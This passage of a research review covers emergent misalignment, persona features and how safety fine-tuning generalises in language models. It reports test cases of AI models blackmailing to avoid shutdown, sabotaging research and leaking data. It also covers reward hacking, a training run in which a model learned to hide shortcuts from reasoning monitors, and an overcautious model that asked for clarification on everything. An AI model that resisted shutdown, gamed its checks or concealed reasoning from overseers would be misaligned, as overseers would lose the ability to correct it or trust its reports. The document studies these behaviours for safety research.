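In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They discovered that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in some answers that had nothing to do with code, and called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

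Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code didn't cause it either. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two insecure-code versions imply different things about the person answering. Supplying flawed code for a security lesson is helpful, but supplying it in reply to an ordinary request is careless or malicious.

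### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect extends beyond code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on any set of wrong answers, but not when trained on correct ones. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish.

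Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers in a single subject. A numerical reward carries much less information about how a bad adviser talks than thousands of written examples do. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can produce broad misalignment so easily because the model already has a representation of it.

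To look for that representation, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's middle-layer activity into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then steered the original model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better, and almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

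In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The explanation is the four-step argument with a bad character in place of gender. The model has learned from stories what such characters are like. The wrong answers in the training set are ones a reckless character would give, so training on them strengthens the model's representation of that character. The same representation makes crime and cruelty more likely, so they appear in the model's answers on other subjects.

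The model could instead have learned a narrower lesson, such as giving bad advice only about cars. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen because the broad solution is easier to find in training. The last-layer formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose a medical question has a coordinate of 2 for a general concept of recklessness and 0.5 for a concept of bad medicine. Each training step on that question changes its answer in proportion to 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, and 4 of this comes through the general concept. The answer to a question about money, with coordinates of 2 and 0, therefore changes 94% as much.

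If the general coordinate were 0.5 for both questions and the medical one were 2, the money question would receive only 6%. The model could learn the medical lesson equally fast in both cases, but how far the lesson spread would depend on which concept was stronger before training.

### Removing the persona during training

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after bad training. Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference between the two sets of representations reflected the speaker's described character. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code, and kept the four main directions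 of difference in each.

The resulting sets of directions had an overlap of 0.513, where 1 is complete overlap and random sets would score about 0.0008. Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the representations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice and, in a separate test, added them to the original model.

| Model | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
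| Same training, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same training, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Original model, with the persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Misalignment fell by about a third when the directions were removed only after training. The model therefore seems to need them to learn the broad behaviour in this way, but can partly show it without them after training.

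The main weakness is that the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not an independent measurement, but it gives no evidence that the edit separated the narrow lesson from the broad one. The edit may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. Preventing a model from learning a correction at all does not help control how far the correction spreads.

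The study covers one model, and some of its results fit the persona explanation poorly. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code made 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned, while the same code presented as educational made 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned, the opposite of the original control result. The first training step did differ as expected, pushing more strongly towards misaligned answers when the code wasn't presented as educational. But a step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed in that direction slightly more than a step on insecure code, so much of the early change comes from fine-tuning in general.

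Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found more evidence of general damage. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently each character answered fell by an average of 75%. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, and reduced consistency by 60%.

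Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training both strengthens a bad character and degrades the model's representations of characters. The secure-code results suggest that a correction could have some of the same side effects. Researchers could mistake this damage for the spread of the correction if they don't compare the corrected model with one trained on neutral examples.

### Distance from the training examples

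If training simply switched the model to an evil character, it should behave badly on every subject that gives it the opportunity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it behaves worst on prompts that resemble the training examples. They measured resemblance in the original model, before any bad training:

distance = 1 − cos( *h*, *h̄* ),

where *h* is the middle-layer representation of a new prompt, *h̄* is the average representation of the training prompts, and cos is the cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. A language model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 822 real user prompts.

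Distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. For the original models the correlation was −0.07, so it is unlikely that closer prompts get worse answers from any model. Developers could therefore estimate before training a model where the effects will spread.

Distance predicts the rating of a single answer less well than the figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the random variation, and they reported the layer with the best result for each model. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model to misbehave. Open-endedness had no such relationship with distance for insecure code, so it doesn't explain that result.

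Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but in three models the correlation between distance and the change in harmfulness was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the harmfulness ratings of other prompts predicted the change better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Whatever determines spread between subjects doesn't fully explain why the answers to two versions of the same question differ in harmfulness.

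The format of the training examples mattered as much as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about exercise and blood donation, for example, became a request for a function that returns the same bad advice. They also rewrote insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. Changing only the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The advice versions had the stronger effect, and they were also closer to the test questions, which were in ordinary prose. The quiz format had the same role in the worked example of the nurse.

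Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that one direction causes misalignment in all these models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions extracted after training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

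Overlap between the two directions doesn't easily explain that increase, because they were almost perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction may have removed something that was restraining the model, or it may have disturbed the model more generally. Either way, an edit that works on one model can make another worse, even when both started from the same original model.

Comparing training with prompting gives further reason to doubt that training changes a model's character completely. When four models were told to be evil, their harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance from the insecure-code training set, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69. After training on that set, all four were less harmful further from it, with a strong average correlation of −0.75.

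### Can both explanations be right?

The persona and distance explanations address different questions. Nadaf's directions show that the original model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way in code and in medicine. Li and colleagues' directions show that training on code changed the model differently from training on medical advice. A model could therefore have one concept of recklessness covering both subjects, while training on code changes its behaviour mostly through something other than that concept.

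Wang and colleagues' results fit this view. The persona features became more active in every misaligned model, but their mixture differed between training sets and was most unusual for insecure code. Models trained on code produced more text about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice produced harmful advice more often.

Steering can't show how much of the spread comes from the persona, because adding a villain's representation should make almost any model talk like a villain, whatever caused its misalignment. Removing the persona directions during training gives better evidence, since this prevented misalignment and removing random directions didn't. However, the trained behaviour was also lost, which weakens that evidence. Distance is more useful for predicting which prompts the training will affect, but it doesn't identify what those prompts have in common.

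### A formula for how much behaviour spreads

Distance ranks prompts by how strongly training will affect them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried to predict the size of the effect. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

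For each pair of subjects, the rates followed roughly the same line across models, sizes and training settings:

Φ⁻¹( *p*(new) ) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹( *p*(trained) ).

Here *p*(trained) is the rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject and *p*(new) is the rate on the new one. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, turning 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. A rise from 84% to 98% therefore counts the same as a rise from 50% to 84%, which allows for how little room a rate has to rise near 100%. The slope β measures how strongly changes on the trained subject carry over, and the intercept α sets the rate on the new subject when the trained rate is 50%.

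Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large parameters moved models along the line but barely changed its slope. Changing them reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the trained behaviour.

The choice of layers did change the slope. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table shows what these slopes predict if both lines have an intercept of −0.5, a value chosen here for illustration.

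| Unsafe answers about medicine | Predicted for home repairs, first three layers trained | Predicted for home repairs, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

For example, 90% becomes 1.28 on the probit scale. With a slope of 0.63, the prediction is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which converts back to 62%. The smaller slope lowers the predicted spread only when the model has learned the trained behaviour well, and can raise it when the rate of that behaviour is low.

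To check this without relying on the fitted lines, the researchers paired early-layer and late-layer models that had learned the trained behaviour about equally well. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer model's rate of unsafe answers on the new subject was typically only 2 percentage points lower than the early-layer model's. When both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the trained subject, the late-layer model's rate on the new subject was typically 28 points lower.

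The formula is less precise when applied to a new model. When the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. A developer would also need to measure several trained models before making a prediction, because the line differs for each pair of subjects.

These results mostly concern spread between closely related contexts, from one kind of advice to another. The bad behaviour was also milder than in the original experiments. On a large set of medical and home-repair answers, the researchers' own judge rated 25.4% unsafe, but only 4.3% counted as misaligned under the criteria from Betley and colleagues. The slopes are therefore weak evidence about how far training on bad medical advice leads a model to praise dictators.

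Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, so a model that flattered users about law did so about as often on other subjects. But layer depth affected a harmless skill in the same way as unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Its scores on the new tests followed its score on the original test more closely when they had trained earlier layers.

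This suggests that training early layers might help a correction carry over, and training late layers might help contain it. Part of the reason may be that early layers feed into all later layers, but the researchers don't have an explanation, and steering different layers didn't produce the same pattern. Nobody in these experiments trained a stereotype correction into selected layers to see whether it behaves like unsafe advice or like sycophancy.

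### Repairing a misaligned model

Researchers can also study corrections by training an emergently misaligned model on good answers and measuring whether it recovers. OpenAI's researchers took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, it no longer gave misaligned answers to their general questions. When they instead fine-tuned it on a similar number of correct answers about health, which had nothing to do with code, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

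By the end of training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had almost removed the broad bad behaviour, but it had done less to correct the insecure coding that caused it. A test that covered only general questions would have missed this difference between the two models.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a quick repair can also depend on superficial features of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it.

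Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that answer length largely explained the apparently rapid repair. The model may have learned to write long answers and to be cautious when writing them.

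Nadaf reads the result more narrowly. He thinks matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but didn't cast doubt on the original misalignment, because the mismatch was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues had added. This is a fair reading of the clearest result, which concerns what happened when the bad training resumed. Rao and colleagues also say their findings don't show that emergent misalignment is absent. They tested only one model, and their length problem may not apply to OpenAI's repair, which used different data.

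A repair can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues in which a model stopped showing misalignment on general tests after later training on harmless data, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. Aligned models show a similar pattern when they reject an openly stated stereotype but still use it in a word-pairing task. In both cases, the correction works on the prompts a tester is most likely to try.

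### From bad behaviour to corrections

The findings about format and distance probably apply most directly to corrections, because they depend on how the model represents prompts rather than on the traits of a villain. A developer who corrects the model's completions of "The nurse said that" could use the original model's representations to measure how close reference letters and hiring prompts are to the training examples, then add examples of the most distant kinds of prompt. The developer would still need to test small differences in wording, because distance predicts their effects poorly.

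The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to stereotype corrections. Stories contain many villains who behave badly in several ways at once, so one kind of bad behaviour is good evidence of the others. Calling a nurse "she" is much weaker evidence of a speaker's character, because decent people do it too, including people who would object to an openly sexist remark. Correcting the pronoun may therefore change little else in the model's behaviour. If so, stereotype corrections should spread less than training on insecure code does, even in a model with a general concept of gender.

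OpenAI's rapid repair may be a special case for a similar reason. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o extensively as a helpful assistant, so the good examples only had to restore behaviour that the model had recently shown. If a model learned a stereotype in pretraining and later training never removed it, there is no earlier good behaviour to restore.

The proportion of relevant examples also affects how far training spreads. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health answers, or about 75% of the code answers, were wrong. A few corrections about gender in a large, general training set may therefore have no visible effect in other contexts. But activity in the toxic persona feature rose when 5% of the examples were wrong, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. Developers might similarly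 be able to detect a correction spreading inside a model before it changes the model's answers.

A badly designed correction could also spread something unwanted. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. The model misbehaved more on unrelated questions when it was trained on answers to which it had originally assigned a lower probability. Among models trained on maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The trained models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned a higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

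The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events. They generated one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false, and another by giving a model a description of a world in which the falsehood was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the examples in either set.

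These experiments didn't involve stereotypes, but they suggest a difference between two ways of correcting the nurse example. A model trained to say that most nurses are men, which is false, might also learn to say other things that it represents as untrue. Training it to use "they" when the text doesn't state a nurse's sex wouldn't require it to say anything false.

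## Results from AI developers' own safety training

Fine-tuning experiments like these add one small dataset to a finished model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also control the earlier stages of their models' training, and in 2026 all three published results on how far their safety training carries over. These results concern misconduct such as blackmail and cheating rather than stereotypes, but they cover whether training carries over from conversation to tool use, which the studies of stereotypes left out.

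### Why training for chatbots failed in agents

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email, which shows that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in Anthropic's training in good conduct. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but did not carry over to a model that can send emails itself. The researchers also considered whether the conduct training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether training in skills such as coding had caused bad side effects.

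Their case against the other two explanations is weaker than their case for the gap. They point out that misconduct kept falling as they gave the models more reinforcement learning. But that training used only exercises aimed at preventing harm, so it can't show whether training in coding or other skills had contributed to the misconduct.

A small change to the training conversations helped narrow the gap. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model could call to conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The tools were never useful, and the users' messages stayed the same. The model's conduct in the dilemmas then improved slightly but significantly faster than with plain conversations. A list of tools may link training conversations to agent tasks, as the quiz format linked otherwise different prompts in the worked example of the nurse. The researchers also made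 the opening instructions more varied and complex, so the tools may not account for all of the faster improvement.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of tests it had failed reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of these near-copies and trained the model on about 10,000 answers in which it behaved well. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

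They then gave the model an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and respect established rules, generated new answers, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new set it also discussed its ethical obligations. Training on the new answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The model sets out the considerations and leaves the decision to the people responsible. The model has no tools in these conversations and no interests of its own at stake.

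| Training data | Misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasons (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

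Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and led to better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on near-copies risky, because developers no longer see the misbehaviour in tests even though most of the problem remains.

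The comparison between advice and near-copies is not quite fair, because the advice went through a rewriting step that the near-copies don't seem to have had. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. When the advice was not rewritten, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Training on near-copies with equally careful answers would show how much of the benefit comes from moving the dilemma to the user.

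The reasons also may not have caused the improvement. In the learning-dynamics formula, training has little effect when the model already gives the target answer a high probability. Claude behaved well in 78% of the dilemmas before training, so training it on its own good answers may have taught it little. Answers generated with an extra instruction differ more from what the model would normally write, which would make them more effective even if their reasons didn't matter.

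Reasons could also help more directly, because a model predicts each word partly from what it has already written. In the original tests, a model that chose blackmail might first call it "an ethical gray area". After the advice training, the model went through five options, described blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. Once a model has written that blackmail is wrong, it is much less likely to write a threat. In terms of the four-step argument, training a model to discuss ethics also makes it activate the relevant concepts before it acts.

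This would explain why training alone achieved so little in *Debias It Yourself*, where most of the tests didn't let the model write out an explanation. In the nurse example, training on answers that explain why the sentence doesn't specify the nurse's sex might help an agent that discusses each job applicant before ranking them, but might do little for one that outputs only the ranking.

### Falling back on pretraining

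Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. A prompt about an AI that faces shutdown resembles the opening of a science fiction story, and in many such stories the AI turns on its makers.

In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Part of the safety training therefore seems to be tied to the character called Claude, and it has less effect when the model plays someone else. This resembles the race experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which the aligned model rejected stereotypes when it interpreted "black" as a race but not when it interpreted it as a colour. The name can't fully explain the misconduct, though, because it was still fairly common when the AI was called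 Claude.

Because stories might be contributing to the problem, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chat examples. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chat examples, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar dilemmas. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories described how a character handled criticism or set boundaries, so that the training data would include the reasons for the behaviour as well as the behaviour.

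The model learned facts about the constitution better from these documents than from the same content in chat form. Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, which matters because a correction is useless to developers if later training erases it. The results also come from models at the scale of real products, which is rare in research on transfer. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated the data and designed the tests. It also changed many parts of its training between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement in the finished models can't be credited to any one method. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully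 understand why the documents work, and that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

### The same examples with different explanations

In Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, explanations and examples come in separate stages, which makes their effects easier to tell apart. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

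1. Write a specification that describes the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Train a base model on many generated documents that discuss the specification, written like ordinary web text.
3. Fine-tune the model on conversations that show the behaviour.

A toy experiment tested whether the documents determine what the model learns from the conversations. The conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese for its affordability, its association with America, or just its taste. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

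The copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Documents alone had a weaker effect than documents combined with the cheese examples, so the examples contributed to the effect.

The last-layer formula offers one possible explanation. Suppose a choice between cheeses has coordinates (1, 0.2, 0.2) for taste, affordability and American origin, and a choice between a cheap print and an expensive painting has coordinates (0, 1, 0). A training step on the cheese choice changes the cheese answer in proportion to 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.08 and the art answer in proportion to 0.2, or 19% as much. If the documents raise the affordability coordinate for cheese to 2, the figures become 5.04 and 2, so the art answer changes 40% as much as the cheese answer. The answer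 to a question about American culture, (0, 0, 1), changes only 4% as much. Li and colleagues didn't examine the models' representations, so they can't confirm this explanation.

The experiment is relevant to the dispute over whether training teaches a model the intended concept or a close substitute. The cheese examples fit both values equally well, and the documents determined which one the model learned. A developer correcting the nurse example could likewise add documents that explain why a model shouldn't guess a person's sex from their job. The model might then be less likely to learn a narrow rule about nurses.

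Li and colleagues next tested the method on agents. Their specification explained, among other things, how fear of being replaced can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, but in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent, found information suggesting it might be replaced, and had the chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The table compares the method with fine-tuning on examples that include written reasoning about the specification.

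| Model | Misconduct before | Examples with reasoning, no documents | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

This is strong evidence of transfer from conversation to tool use. The topic changed little, however, because the researchers wrote the specification to address self-preservation, which the tests also measured. The method needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result, though it also used 41 million tokens of documents. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct without any documents.

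Li and colleagues compared a specification of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split them into detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how often the model misinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the explanations cut this from 20% to 2%, while the subrules cut it only to 12%. Explanations therefore seem to help a model apply a rule as intended, though a sufficiently detailed list of rules can also help.

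### Conflicting examples and weaker results

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the idea outside the large companies in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found it fragile. They invented a shipping office in which a model assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. As in the cheese experiment, the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both motives.

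After training on the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time when the two motives conflicted. When the researchers changed 2% of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

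A further experiment tested whether training on some rules carries over to others, much as correcting a model's behaviour towards one occupation might change its behaviour towards another. All the documents covered the whole charter, but the fine-tuning examples showed only some of its rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, the charter documents raised compliance with the rules left out of the examples from 19% to 53%. In a smaller Gemma model, compliance with those rules rose only from 26% to 37%. Compliance with the demonstrated rules was near perfect with or without the charter documents. Replacing the documents' examples of the missing rules with general descriptions weakened the transfer further.

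The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In another Gemma model, they increased charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers allowed written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

These failures may not apply fully to corrections about gender. The four-step argument relies on concepts that a model already has, but the charter was an invented set of rules about qualifications and waiting times. Pretraining teaches a model far more about fairness or gender than 190 million tokens can teach it about the charter. The researchers also ran most conditions only once. Still, 2% of the examples in a real training set could easily conflict with a correction. If raters often accept "she" for the nurse, their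 judgements could outweigh a document that explains why the model shouldn't assume the nurse is a woman.

OpenAI had less success with stories. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose to behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then learned maths, coding and reasoning.

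On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. In conversation, both usually did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. In tests with tools, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make alignment more prominent to the model. The contrast with Anthropic's results could come from the documents, the later training or the tests. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, and in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the documents worked far better combined with examples of good behaviour than alone.

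Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports results that fall between these two. Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on single answers to users who wanted difficult advice. The model's conduct improved on all four safety tests. Two of the tests involved tools and three involved longer exchanges. Training on documents beforehand helped in most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. As with the charter, the models could list the intended traits before they reliably acted on them.

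The researchers also saw a correction spread too far. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable on its own, but so many ended in a question that the model learned to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". This is a version of the queen's problem. Adding examples where the model should just answer would teach it when not to ask, and the researchers recommend mixing in ordinary training data for a similar reason.

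They also found that training without any tool calls sometimes made the model worse at using tools. A model that can't operate a tool may make up an excuse that looks like a principled refusal. Some apparent transfer to tool use could therefore be a loss of skill, so researchers need to check that the corrected model can still do harmless tasks with the same tools.

Which training stage matters most may differ between companies. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers fine-tuned pretrained versions of two Gemini models on example answers and did no further training. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products on safety tests, so later reinforcement learning seems to add little to Gemini's safety. Anthropic, however, found that reinforcement learning continued to improve Claude's conduct.

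### Good conduct that spreads from one subject

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that good conduct can spread from one subject to many, as bad conduct can in emergent misalignment. They trained a model with OpenAI's usual kind of reinforcement learning, but included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and fairness to everyone. They compared it with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of training, but none of these conversations.

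The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating on tasks, harmful advice and other problems. Many of these benchmarks measure similar things, so they aren't 53 independent tests. Limiting the subjects of the extra conversations gives a clearer test. When all the extra conversations were about health, the model also became less deceptive and cheated less in other subjects. When none were about health or science, its answers about health still improved.

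The matched comparison model rules out a general benefit from more training, a check that many studies of bias lack. Even the health-only training was broad, because it rewarded several traits at once. A correction to one pronoun gives the model much less to generalise from. Fairness was one of the trained traits, but the gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues highlight are in honesty, cheating and health, so they are only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

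None of these company studies identifies the internal concepts that carried the training to new situations. A smaller experiment, in *may research note*, comes closer. Researchers used preference training to teach Olmo-2-7B one of nine rules at a time, including rules against lying, discrimination and stereotypes. They then measured how training on one rule changed the model's support for each of the others:

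transfer = (*a*(after) − *a*(before)) / (1 − *a*(before)),

where *a* is how often the model puts the other rule first when it conflicts with another value. If training against lying raises the model's support for avoiding stereotypes from 60% to 80%, the transfer is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, or half the possible improvement.

The researchers also found a direction for each rule in the model's representations. Pairs of rules with more similar directions tended to have more transfer between them, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Similarity between written descriptions of the rules predicted transfer less well. The same pair's transfer in a different model was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.63. The link between similarity and transfer supports the idea that shared representations affect how far a correction spreads, but the similarity of two directions leaves most of the variation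 in transfer unexplained.

### Cheating without mentioning it

A Google training run provides the clearest case of a model that learned the wrong lesson from a correction. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating, which here means earning the reward without doing the task, such as by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the work.

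*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. The grader could see the model's written reasoning, so training acted on the reasoning as well as on the solutions. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

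Suppose the signs of cheating reflect the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start, 89 that it mentioned and 11 that it didn't. By the end it would have taken 126, 80 that it mentioned and 46 that it didn't. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the correction by the words in the reasoning would have thought it a success, but much of the 61% fall would have come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

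The reward probably explains the result. If the grader marked down shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned, the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning them, and an undetected shortcut still earned full marks, so this kind of training favours cheating silently over not cheating. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. The comparison doesn't show that this pressure also caused the rise in cheating, which could have come from ordinary reward for shortcuts that worked.

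Anthropic has also trained on its models' written reasoning, by accident and more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood Research warns that such errors can make a model's planned bad behaviour look unintentional.

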